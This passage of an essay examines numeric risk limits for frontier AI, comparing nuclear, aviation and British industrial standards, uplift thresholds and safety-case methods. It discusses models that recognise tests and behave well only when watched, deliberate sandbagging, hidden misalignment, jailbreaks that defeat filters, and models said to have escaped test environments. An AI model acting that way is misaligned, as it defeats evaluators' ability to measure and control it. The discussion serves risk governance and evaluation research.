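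Companies may do more of the work under Part 53, the NRC's new licensing rules for reactors, which applicants can choose instead of the older rules. Part 53 requires applicants to demonstrate safety with "comprehensive risk metrics", according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). Applicants propose both the metrics and the related performance objectives, according to Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear*. The NRC defends this flexibility as a way to accommodate very different designs while keeping public risk below accepted standards. It must still approve what an applicant proposes, but this arrangement is closer to letting companies set their own thresholds, subject to a regulator's veto, than to imposing a fixed limit.

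Regulators often rely more on engineering rules than on the probability of failure. The most important rule in aircraft design is that no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely. A component whose failure would be catastrophic normally needs a backup, even if the manufacturer calculates a one-in-a-trillion chance of that failure. The FAA generally does not accept a calculation alone as proof that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, because the analysis is too uncertain. Its original circular, *AC 25.1309-1*, already presented such calculations as a supplement to the judgement of its certification staff.

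British inspectors also begin with good practice. HSE expects employers to adopt recognised precautions whatever their own risk estimates say. If good practice calls for a guard on a machine, the employer must fit one even if someone uses the machine for only a few minutes a year. According to its *Expert guidance on risk management*, HSE asks for a more explicit demonstration when the work is so unusual that no good practice exists yet, or when a disaster is possible.

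Where nobody can estimate a probability, regulators tend to limit something else:

- For many chemicals, HSE could not work out how exposure relates to the chance of disease, so it limited the concentration in the air.
- The FAA exempts some evacuation equipment from its probability rules, because too many things could lead to an evacuation, and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.
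- The NRC's Part 53 limits the radiation dose at the edge of a site in certain accidents that the designer must assume will happen.
- Britain banned the industrial chemical 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, because no method of control seemed reliable enough.

When the likelihood of harm is highly uncertain, HSE assumes that the event will happen and focuses on the consequences. This is much more cautious than leaving the risk out of the calculation, and it lets a regulator act before the science is settled. It could also justify banning almost anything with a conceivable catastrophic outcome, which is presumably why HSE also requires its measures to be proportionate.

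Even when the numbers aren't binding, they let a regulator compare very different plants on one scale and notice when its own rules are too weak or needlessly strict. The NRC uses its core-damage benchmark to help decide whether it can justify ordering improvements at existing plants. If a plant's estimated core-damage risk is above 1 in 10,000 per year, any changes its operator proposes should lower the risk or leave it the same.

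A number can also set the point at which a regulator stops demanding improvements. Without one, a company has no protection against demands for ever smaller improvements. In its 1983 trial policy, the NRC ruled out further cost-benefit analysis for plants that met every objective. HSE's broadly acceptable level has a similar effect, though companies must still take cheap precautions.

On July 1, 2026, the NRC proposed removing the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable", the American counterpart of ALARP, from its radiation protection rules while keeping the numeric exposure limits (Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026)). Britain still combines numeric limits with a duty to do better than them, for example in its rules on asbestos (HSE, 2025). If the NRC adopts the change, limits chosen as outer boundaries will matter much more and become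 the standard itself, because an operator that meets them will have less reason to reduce exposure further.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had to meet the one-in-a-billion standard, but two of them crashed within five months of each other. The crash of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 killed 189 people, and the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019 killed 157.

Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. It relied on one of the two sensors that measured the angle of the wings to the oncoming air. When that sensor gave a false reading, the software pushed the nose down repeatedly and the pilots could not recover.

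Authorities grounded the aircraft in March 2019, when airlines had about 387 of them and the oldest had been in service for 22 months. Even if every one had flown day and night since the first delivery, the fleet would have flown only about 6 million hours. Two crashes in 6 million hours is a rate more than 300 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

But Boeing had not applied that limit to this failure. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, reported in September 2019 that Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and counter it promptly. The limit for a major failure is about one per 100,000 flight hours. Faulty sensors had caused three known activations, including one that the crew survived on the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed. The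 fleet had probably flown enough hours for three activations to fall within the limit.

The classification also meant that the engineering rule did not apply. Had Boeing classified the failure as catastrophic, the rule would have barred the software from depending on one sensor, whatever probability Boeing calculated. A single judgement about how pilots would react therefore decided both which number applied and whether the aircraft needed a backup.

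Boeing had evidence against that judgement. According to the House transportation committee's final report of September 2020, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had found the result catastrophic.

The FAA might have caught the mistake, but it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. Delegation is normal in aviation because the agency could not employ enough specialists to check every component, and aviation had been very safe during the decades it was used. Delegation made this failure easier but was not the only cause. Boeing made the software considerably more powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not learn of the change. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS.

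The regulator also made a poor judgement. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the aircraft could suffer about 15 fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The agency told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction. The second crash came about three months after that estimate.

Congress responded in 2020 with a law that tightened the FAA's control over company employees who act on the agency's behalf. The law also led the FAA's 2024 guidance to put more emphasis on documenting failure modes and how quickly pilots respond to them. A manufacturer can now count on pilots to deal with a failure only if that expectation is consistent with service experience and acceptable human factors evaluations, and the response does not require exceptional skill or strength. The FAA did not change the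 one-in-a-billion figure.

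## What would a numeric limit for AI look like?

Researchers have suggested several numbers for AI, but few of them limit risk as the figures for reactors and chemical plants do. Most are placeholders or measure what a model can do. The only explicit ceiling on the chance of human extinction comes from remarks to journalists.

### Placeholders and example tiers

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung used the letters X and Y in place of figures in their 2024 thresholds. The one percentage they give, 0.01%, is an example, not a recommendation. They are more definite about what should make a limit stricter. A developer that has analysed only one route to mass deaths should accept less risk from it than a developer that has analysed ten routes together, because the other nine add risk that the first developer hasn't counted. A monthly limit should also be lower than a yearly one.

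*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a working scheme. The memo, which draws on an expert meeting convened by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, suggests sorting systems by expected harm into tiers such as acceptable, risky, dangerous and unacceptable. In its example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. For relatively insignificant harm, the figures are 85% and 95%. These numbers are only illustrative. If "serious harm" meant 50 deaths in a year, a 1% chance would be 50 times Britain's limit for a major industrial site.

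The tiers would let a developer estimate its model's risk, then choose the cheapest set of safeguards that brings the model into an acceptable tier. Caputo and colleagues imagine a safeguard that cuts successful misuse by 10% and costs $500,000. A model that starts at ten times its limit would need about 22 such safeguards, since 0.9²² ≈ 0.1, at a total cost of $11 million. This assumes the safeguards work independently, which is optimistic because one jailbreak can defeat several filters.

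Because estimates will be wrong, the memo also calls for safety buffers that grow with measurement error and with a model's tier. It recommends starting with cyberattacks, where incident reports already exist and small harms will probably come before large ones. Where nobody can estimate probabilities, developers would define tiers by scenarios, or by capabilities if that fails. Some other schemes start with capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) bases its tiers on a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence, so a high tier does not correspond to any particular chance of harm.

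### Twenty-five points of uplift

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, offer actual figures. Their paper, from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, treats a model as an intolerable risk if it does any of the following at any stage of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack:

- It raises the attacker's probability of success by at least 25 percentage points.
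- It raises the accuracy or completeness of the attack plan by at least 25 points on a 100-point scale.
- It takes a non-expert at least halfway to expert performance, provided that the gain is at least 10 points.

Evaluators would measure these gains in an uplift study. One group of volunteers plans a fictitious attack using only the internet, another uses the internet and the model, and experts rate both sets of plans.

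The 25-point threshold matches an early-warning line Anthropic had set for its own models. A model would cross Anthropic's red line if it let a non-expert perform like an expert. The Berkeley researchers put their threshold halfway to that line to leave a margin of safety, especially for models that anyone can download. They didn't set it lower, since that would have given developers a reason to avoid sensitive tests that detect small gains. This is a sensible way to place a warning line, but the main benchmark in a proposal for limiting developers came from a developer, and nobody derived the number from an acceptable number of deaths.

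It is also hard to say what chance of harm the threshold permits. Take the novice case, with 50 attempts a year and filters that stop nine in ten, and suppose that an attack has five stages, each of which a novice has a 10% chance of completing. Without the model, a novice succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. If the model raises the chance at every stage from 10% to 35%, the added risk is

5 × (0.35⁵ − 0.1⁵) ≈ 1 in 38 per year.

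If it raises the chance at only one stage, the added risk is

5 × (0.35 × 0.1⁴ − 0.1⁵) = 1 in 8,000 per year.

Both models have reached the threshold, but one is about 200 times as dangerous as the other. Although the figure is a percentage, it works as a capability threshold.

The paper's other firm number concerns deception. A model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test. Raman and colleagues would therefore treat a model as an intolerable risk if it correctly tells the two apart at least 60% of the time, unless there is strong evidence that it is aligned. They have low confidence in this threshold, partly because a deceptive model could deliberately fail the test. A model that only guessed would average 50%, but it would reach 60% about one time in ten if the test had only 50 questions.

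The researchers' sample thresholds for several other dangers, including misinformation and automated AI research, still contain placeholder letters instead of numbers. The researchers say they want "good, not perfect" thresholds, and they expect regulators to state explicitly how much risk is tolerable.

### Russell's ceiling for extinction

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has proposed a limit on the risk itself. In an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he compares AI with nuclear power. If an acceptable chance of a meltdown is one in ten million per year, he says, an acceptable chance of extinction "has got to be" between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous.

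The argument's starting figure is uncertain. In Koch's column *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Russell uses a meltdown risk of one in a million, but the American benchmark for core damage is 1 in 10,000. His multiples imply that AI now carries an extinction risk of roughly 1 in 1,000 per year. That is well below the 10% to 25% that the interview attributes to technology executives, although those estimates have no stated period.

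Russell's ceiling is lenient in one respect, because it makes extinction only 10 to 100 times less acceptable than a meltdown, although extinction would kill everyone. If a meltdown killed 1,000 people and tolerance fell in proportion to deaths, the limit for eight billion deaths would be 1 in 80 trillion. His figure is best read as an upper bound that almost anyone should accept. According to NDTV, he has also asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence", which would require many more numbers.

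### What experts would base a number on

Schuett and colleagues asked experts how people should arrive at an acceptable probability, but did not ask them to name one. Of the 379 experts they invited, 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts and the rest were researchers from outside it. The 13 questions included what qualities thresholds should have, how to justify them and what should happen when a company exceeds one. Every question was optional, and most of the statements about risk thresholds received ratings from only about 115 to 140 of the 166 participants.

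| Statement | Average, from −2 to 2 |
|---|---|
| There should be a threshold above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Different harms should have different risk thresholds | 1.22 |
| Risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions | 1.22 |
| There should be a lower threshold, below which risk is broadly acceptable | 0.91 |
| Between the two, companies should reduce risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate | 0.90 |
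| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment | 0.00 |
| There should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |

These answers amount to an endorsement of the British system, but respondents' support for numeric thresholds was weaker. Nearly a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be quantitative, the largest neutral share for any statement.

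The experts gave almost equal support to basing risk thresholds on expert opinion (0.63), limits in other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). But they agreed even more strongly that limits from other industries might not apply to AI (0.82). They were neutral about Starr's method, which infers thresholds from the risks people take in everyday life (−0.02).

Public input scored 0.66, below the 1.12 for input from AI companies. Some participants doubted that the public knew enough about the technology to contribute much. That worry is reasonable when choosing a test, but much less so when deciding how great a risk of death people should bear.

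### Stretching a British limit to a million deaths

A regulator that borrowed limits from another industry would have to extend them to much larger disasters. The following calculation, which is an illustration and not a proposed rule, starts from HSE's criterion for a major industrial site, a maximum chance of 1 in 5,000 per year of an accident that kills 50 or more people.

Suppose the regulator wants a limit for an AI disaster that kills a million people, which is 20,000 times as many. If tolerance falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit is

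1/5,000 × 1/20,000 = 1 in 100 million per year.

This keeps expected deaths at 0.01 per year, the same as for the industrial site. If tolerance falls with the square of the number of deaths, as it does on the Dutch line, the limit is

1/5,000 × 1/20,000² = 5 in 10 trillion per year.

The second limit is 20,000 times stricter than the first. The British and Dutch figures for an accident with 50 deaths differ by a factor of only 500, so for very large disasters the choice of slope can matter more than the choice of starting point. Choosing a slope is a value judgement, so no experiment can show which one is right.

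If developers release 20 frontier models a year and the regulator divides the looser limit equally among them, each model may add

1/100,000,000 × 1/20 = 1 in 2 billion per year.

Even this allowance is too high if models stay in use for more than a year. With a two-year life, 40 models would be in use at once, and each could add a risk of only 1 in 4 billion. In the novice case, where five attackers a year get past the filters, a model could then raise each attacker's chance of success by no more than 1 in 20 billion, a limit that may be impossible to check.

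### An insider's estimate against the limit

In September 2026, an argument about extinction risk reached the general public after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon's post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives" drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, then personally estimated the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81*.

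Spread evenly, a 10% chance over ten years is about 1% per year. Extinction would kill everybody, so it would add 1% per year to each person's own chance of dying. A regulator can therefore compare the estimate directly with HSE's limit on individual risk to the public, with no need to scale anything up:

1/100 ÷ 1/10,000 = 100.

The estimated risk is 100 times the limit for the public, and ten times the limit for workers in dangerous jobs. It is a million times the looser limit for a disaster with a million deaths.

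A single person's judgement cannot show that AI breaches a limit. Hubinger did not calculate the figure from accident records, and he considered current models low-risk, so most of the danger he foresees must come from models that do not exist yet. But even if his estimate were 100 times too high, the risk would be about 0.1% over the decade, which is right at the limit for the public and still 10,000 times the limit for a million deaths. His estimate would have to be at least 10,000 times too high for the risk to be broadly acceptable by British standards, which means below 1 in a million per year.

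### One model or the whole industry

HSE's criterion applies to one industrial site. Several sites can each impose the maximum allowed risk without putting any one person in much more danger, because different people usually live near each site. But a pandemic that began with one developer's AI model could reach the customers of all the others, so limits for individual models protect people only if somebody also controls the total risk. Caputo and colleagues likewise write that society is accepting risk "from all companies collectively". They want developers to use standardised methods so that governments can see how much each one contributes.

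Adding up the contributions isn't simple, though. Suppose five developers have equally capable models, and each developer's filters stop nine dangerous attempts in ten. Each reports that 10% get through. If would-be attackers try all five models, and the filters fail independently, the share who get help from at least one is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

On the other hand, if each attacker uses only one model, but every developer cautiously assumes that all attackers will use its model, the five developers' estimates add up to five times the real risk. A regulator would have to know how attackers choose between models to tell whether the industry was within its limit.

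A regulator would also have to decide how to divide the limit. Equal shares per developer would give a small laboratory with a weak model the same allowance as OpenAI. Shares based on the number of users would favour established companies, even though a model with few users can be the most dangerous. Shares per release would let a company gain allowance by releasing more versions. The British officials who divided Concorde's allowance had an easier job because they could assume a maximum of 100 catastrophic failure conditions in a finished design. An AI regulator would have to guess how many models companies will release next year.

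### Added risk or total risk

Koessler and colleagues' best-known example limits the increase in the likelihood of harm, while HSE's figures limit the total risk from a site. An AI system could meet one kind of limit and exceed the other, because many of the harms people fear from AI could also happen without it.

Raman and colleagues cite a study by Gryphon Scientific that estimated that accidental releases from laboratories could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years and kill up to 80 million people. Other researchers have heavily disputed the study's assumptions. But if even the lower estimate is about right, the risk from laboratory accidents alone is nearly 8,000 times the illustrative limit of 1 in 100 million per year. A limit on total pandemic risk would then forbid every AI model, including one that made pandemics less likely.

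The scaled limit may be far stricter than what society really tolerates, or society may be too relaxed about its laboratories, as Fischhoff and his colleagues would probably think. Either way, if a danger already exists, a limit for AI has to refer to the risk that AI adds. For extinction caused by a misaligned AI system, the added risk is the total risk, because the risk would be zero without such systems.

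The Berkeley researchers recommend that developers measure a model's added risk against ordinary sources such as the internet and textbooks, rather than only against other available models, because a fixed baseline works better than a moving one. They also point out that a company can withdraw a model it hosts itself but cannot recall one that people have already downloaded.

### Whether benefits can buy risk

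Raman and colleagues think no benefit could justify an intolerable risk, but they want regulators to weigh benefits against risks below that level. Caputo and colleagues would eventually count benefits too, since keeping a useful model off the market also leads to deaths. For now they would leave benefits out, because nobody can yet say how likely a particular model is to help cure cancer, or how to compare a rise in national income with expected deaths from terrorism.

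The economist Charles Jones made the comparison anyway in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, a society can use AI for as long as it likes. AI makes consumption grow by 10% per year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. The society can stop whenever it wants and keep what it has gained. If *u*(*c*) is the value of a year of life at consumption *c*, which starts at 1, the expected value after *T* years is

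e^(−0.01*T*) × *u*(e^(0.10*T*)).

The first part is the chance of surviving, and the second is how good life has become. It makes sense to continue until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the risk, which here is 10%/1% = 10. Jones starts this value at 6, in line with American estimates. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

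How fast it rises depends on γ, the curvature of utility. The higher γ is, the more quickly additional consumption loses value.

| Curvature (γ) | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times the starting level | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

With γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the value of a year of life, so further growth can always justify some additional risk. With γ = 2, the value of a year of life is 7 − 1/*c*. It starts at 6 and never reaches 7, so even unlimited wealth would not justify more than a 1 in 7 chance of extinction. Economists don't agree on the value of γ, and estimates from ordinary financial choices may not apply to people who are 55 times as rich.

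The curvature γ determines when the society should stop using AI, but not whether it should start. It should start if annual growth is more than 6 times the annual risk. With 10% growth, it would accept any risk below about 1.7% per year, and with 3% growth, any risk below 0.5%. Hubinger's estimate implies a risk of 1% per year, 100 times the British limit, which the society would accept with 10% growth but not with 3%. Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI lengthens their lives as well as making them richer, even when γ is high, because AI would then extend lives as well as endanger them.

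A 1% annual risk of death would be unacceptable under HSE's framework whatever the growth rate, because costs and benefits are compared only below the upper limit. Jones's model has no such limit and represents society as one person who receives both the gains and the danger. In practice, people whose incomes AI doesn't raise would face the same 1% risk each year without receiving any of the gains.

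## Can a safety case show that a threshold is met?

Whether a limit is a number or a phrase, someone has to show that a particular model stays within it. Companies in several industries do this with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AI developers have started to adopt the method. A safety case makes a company's reasoning about risk much easier to check, but it can't determine how much risk is acceptable, and its argument may be wrong.

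### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case starts with a top claim about the system. The writer breaks that claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence, such as a test result. The arguments are the reasons for thinking that the evidence supports the narrow claims and the narrow claims together support the top claim.

In the novice case, a developer might claim that releasing its model would add at most 1 in 10,000 per year to the chance of a mass-casualty attack. It could support this with three narrower claims:

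- At most 50 novices a year would attempt an attack with the model's help. The evidence might be police records and intelligence assessments.
- The filters stop at least nine in ten of them. The evidence would come from testers who tried to get past the filters.
- The model raises each remaining novice's chance of success by no more than 1 in 50,000. The evidence might combine laboratory trials with expert judgement.

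The argument connects the claims with the multiplication used earlier: 50 × 0.1 × 1/50,000 = 1 in 10,000. A reader who doubts the conclusion can point to the step they reject, which is hard to do with a long list of test scores. They can also see that this case covers only novices, so the developer needs another claim about skilled attackers.

### After Piper Alpha

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), safety cases began in Britain's nuclear industry, but an explosion on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, made them much more prominent. On July 6, 1988, the night shift started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked and exploded, killing 167 people.

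Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990. He wanted to move away from a system in which inspectors mainly checked platforms against detailed rules, because a platform could satisfy every rule without anyone having studied how an explosion would spread through it. Regulations in 1992 required each operator to identify the major hazards in a written safety case and show that it had reduced the risks as far as reasonably practicable. An operator could not run a platform unless HSE accepted the case.

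This division of labour makes sense because the operator knows the platform best but also has the most to gain from a favourable answer. HSE also supplied part of the standard. Every platform needs a refuge where the crew can shelter until they escape, and HSE's guidance put the acceptable frequency of losing that refuge at no more than about 1 in 1,000 per year. Operators did not choose this figure, but they had to work out how to show that they met it.

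### The top claim needs a threshold

Calling a model "safe enough" means very little until somebody defines "enough". In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) treat the phrase as interchangeable with "does not pose unacceptable risk", which is reasonable but leaves open which risks are unacceptable. They see a role for safety cases both in companies' own decisions and in government regulation. A developer could submit much the same document in either setting, but the settings would differ in who chose the threshold in the top claim and who could reject the argument.

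The two developers from the European example have identical models but would make different top claims. Developer A would claim that its filters stop at least 80% of attempts, and the evidence supports this. Developer B would claim that the added risk is at most 1 in 10,000 per year, and the same evidence refutes this. A regulator who checked only whether each argument was sound would approve A's model and reject B's.

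A safety case involves other choices besides the threshold. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, points out that developers also decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without prescribing them. It would help the AI Office notice when two developers mean different things by "safe", but the office would still need some basis for preferring one meaning.

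Someone must also decide what the safety case covers. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) writes that safety engineers usually do this by drawing a boundary around the parts of the world they control and specifying the conditions in which the system will operate. They usually consider harm from intended use, not from deliberate misuse.

These conventions fit an AI model badly. People use a general-purpose model for almost anything, and in the novice case the risk comes entirely from misuse. A boundary around the test environment is also less reassuring after a year in which several models escaped their test environments. Long concludes that engineers who apply the established methods to very capable AI soon run into unsolved scientific questions about how such systems work. That is a good reason to be modest about AI safety cases, but writing down even a doubtful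 boundary lets others challenge it.

### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make into four families, each based on a different reason for thinking that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

| Family | The developer argues that | In the novice case |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model can't cause a catastrophe, even if someone wants it to | The model knows too little biology to help |
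| Control | Outside measures would prevent the harm | Filters and vetting stop almost all dangerous requests |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause harm but will behave well | The model reliably recognises and refuses dangerous requests, however people phrase them |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe | A trusted AI system reviews the evidence and approves the release |

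An inability argument is the easiest to make, because a developer who can show that a model is too weak to be dangerous doesn't need to know what its motives are or how well the filters work. The argument stops working as models improve. OpenAI could not use it for hacking once it had placed Astra at its Critical level, and by May 2025 Anthropic could no longer make a strong inability argument for biology.

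Developers then have to rely on control or trustworthiness, where the evidence is less direct. Testers can measure how often a filter fails against known attacks, but they can't as easily show that a model would behave well in a situation they haven't thought of. Clymer and colleagues reserve deference to AI advisers for systems much more powerful than those of 2024. Deference is difficult to justify because someone must first make a convincing case that the adviser is trustworthy.

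A real safety case would normally combine several families of argument. In the novice case, the developer could argue that the model helps with only some stages of an attack, that filters catch most requests about those stages, and that the model refuses many of the rest. Combining these arguments adds much less if one jailbreak can defeat both the filters and the refusals.

### A cyber argument, step by step

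The most detailed early template, from *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), is for an inability argument about hacking. It starts with the claim that a model lacks capabilities that pose unacceptable cyber risks, then connects that claim to test results through a series of narrower claims. It sets these out in Claims Arguments Evidence, a notation that existed before frontier AI.

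1. **Risk models.** The developer identifies the ways in which the model could lead to serious harm. In one, a criminal gang with no expert hackers uses the model to break into a hospital's network and lock its records. The developer must argue that its list covers all the important routes.
2. **Proxy tasks.** Nobody can test the model on a real hospital, so the developer designs a substitute, such as breaking into a mock network with similar defences. It argues that a model that fails the substitute would also fail the real attack. This works best if the substitute is somewhat easier.
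3. **Evaluation settings.** The developer decides which tools the model gets, how many attempts it may make, and how much help it receives from people. The conditions have to be at least as favourable as those a gang could arrange, or failure will prove little.
4. **Results.** The model fails the tasks under those conditions. The developer argues that it therefore cannot do the harmful thing in the risk model, and repeats the process for the other risk models.

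Companies were already using most of these pieces. The template adds the argument that connects them, which Goemans and colleagues say current practice leaves implicit. A developer can report that a model solved 12% of a set of hacking exercises without explaining why 12% is low enough. The template requires the developer to connect the exercises to an attacker, a target and a harm.

Even perfect results could miss a serious risk that the developer failed to identify at an earlier step. If the developer never considered a gang that uses the model to write convincing emails to hospital staff, its evidence about breaking into networks would not cover that route. The template also doesn't define which cyber risks are unacceptable. The developer has to supply that standard, for example by deciding that a gang able to lock one hospital's records would be too dangerous but a gang able to deface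 a website would not.

### When the argument itself is wrong

A developer's safety case might put the risk of catastrophe at 1 in a million per year, 100 times below a limit of 1 in 10,000. That estimate assumes the safety case's argument is sound.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained the problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using debates about whether a particle accelerator could destroy the Earth. An argument can fail because its theory is wrong, because its model of the situation leaves something out, or because someone made a mistake in the calculation. The real probability of disaster is therefore

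P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(unsound) × P(disaster if unsound).

Suppose reviewers are 95% confident that the developer's argument is sound, and think the risk would be 1 in 100 per year if it weren't. The total is

0.95 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.05 × 1/100 ≈ 5 in 10,000 per year.

This is five times the limit. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is unsound, so the developer would gain almost nothing by lowering its estimate from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion. To meet the limit, it would have to raise confidence in the argument to about 99%, or reduce the risk that would remain if the argument failed.

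In this example, the risk if the argument is unsound is 1 in 100 rather than a certainty, because an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. Nobody knows the right figure for an AI model, but the formula shows where a regulator should look. It also helps explain why aviation authorities require backups whatever the manufacturer calculates, since a backup still works if the calculation was wrong.

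The problem gets worse with longer arguments. If the cyber template's four steps must all hold, and each independently has a 95% chance of being right, the whole argument has only a 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% chance of being sound. With the same risk of 1 in 100 if the argument fails, the total rises to about 1.9 in 1,000 per year, 19 times the limit.

The problem also gets worse as limits get stricter. The illustrative limit for a disaster with a million deaths was 1 in 100 million per year. If the risk when the argument is unsound was still 1 in 100, reviewers could accept at most about a 1 in a million chance that it was unsound. No reviewer could honestly claim that much confidence in an argument about a new kind of technology.

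Stephen Barrett and colleagues tried to put confidence levels on an argument of this kind in *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025). They point out that developers tend to state the top claim as a plain yes or no, for example that deployment doesn't pose unacceptable risk, even though nobody can be that certain. They applied an existing method, Assurance 2.0, to a cyber inability argument. In this method, people search for "defeaters", reasons a step might fail, and resolve them or record any remaining doubt.

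They found it hard to arrive at meaningful numbers but thought that trying improved the safety case. They also proposed ways to decide which defeaters to investigate first and how to report confidence to executives. One suggestion was to have several language models estimate confidence in the lowest-level claims, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. This makes the process easier to repeat, but it may not make the answers more accurate, because similar models may make the same mistakes.

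A regulator could reasonably require a developer to state its confidence, even roughly, and its main defeaters. An executive who reads only "the risk is below the limit" can't tell whether reviewers were 99% or 70% sure of the case.

### Anthropic's eight claims

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is probably the closest thing to a public safety case for a current frontier model. It followed an October 2025 pilot, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. They published the pilot with an internal review and a review by METR.

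The 2026 report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment part has the most formal argument of the three, as a LessWrong post, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic …*, observes. Anthropic organises it around eight claims:

| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| 1. Models have strong covert capabilities, meaning they could do serious harm without anyone noticing | Unlikely |
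| 2. Harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about | Low expected harm |
| 3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that nobody has noticed | Very unlikely |
| 4. Severe, unnoticed misalignment that appears only in certain contexts | Low expected harm |
| 5. Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| 6. Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from unnoticed general misalignment | Somewhat likely |
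| 7. The company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong | Sufficient |
| 8. Risk that somebody deliberately made a model misaligned | Low |

The claims back one another up, so if Anthropic is wrong that its models have no hidden general misalignment, its safeguards might still prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic treats harm from use inside the company separately from harm caused through its customers, and distinguishes reversible threats from irreversible ones. It also separately examines diffuse sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does slightly worse work across many tasks. The drop in quality could be hard to notice in any one task.

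Anthropic supports its third claim with four arguments. Experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones each suggest that hidden general misalignment is "unlikely". Experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour and a review of how the company trained the models each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic concludes that the four arguments together make it "very unlikely".

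Combining weaker arguments into a stronger conclusion is legitimate if they don't all depend on the same assumption. For example, suppose experience with earlier models suggests a 20% chance that the new one has hidden misalignment, and that alignment tests would expose such a model 80% of the time and never condemn a good one. If the model passes, the chance falls to

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 5%.

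Now suppose the model often recognises when it is being tested and behaves well because of that, so the tests would expose it only 30% of the time. The chance after a pass is then (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8), or about 15%. Anthropic lists test recognition as a limitation of its argument, along with the possibility that dangerous abilities appear suddenly as models grow.

Anthropic's words are hard to compare with a numeric limit. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for instance, uses "very unlikely" for any probability from 0 to 10%. Suppose "somewhat likely" means that safeguards have a 60% chance of preventing a catastrophe from a misaligned model that would otherwise cause one. If "very unlikely" means 5%, the remaining risk is 0.05 × 0.4 = 1 in 50. If it means 1 in 10,000, the remaining risk is 1 in 25,000. A regulator with a limit of 1 in 10,000 would have to reject the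 first model but could accept the second, even though the same words describe both.

Anthropic could give ranges instead. A regulator who saw a range from 1 in 50 to 1 in 25,000 would at least know that the evidence cannot yet show whether the threshold is met.

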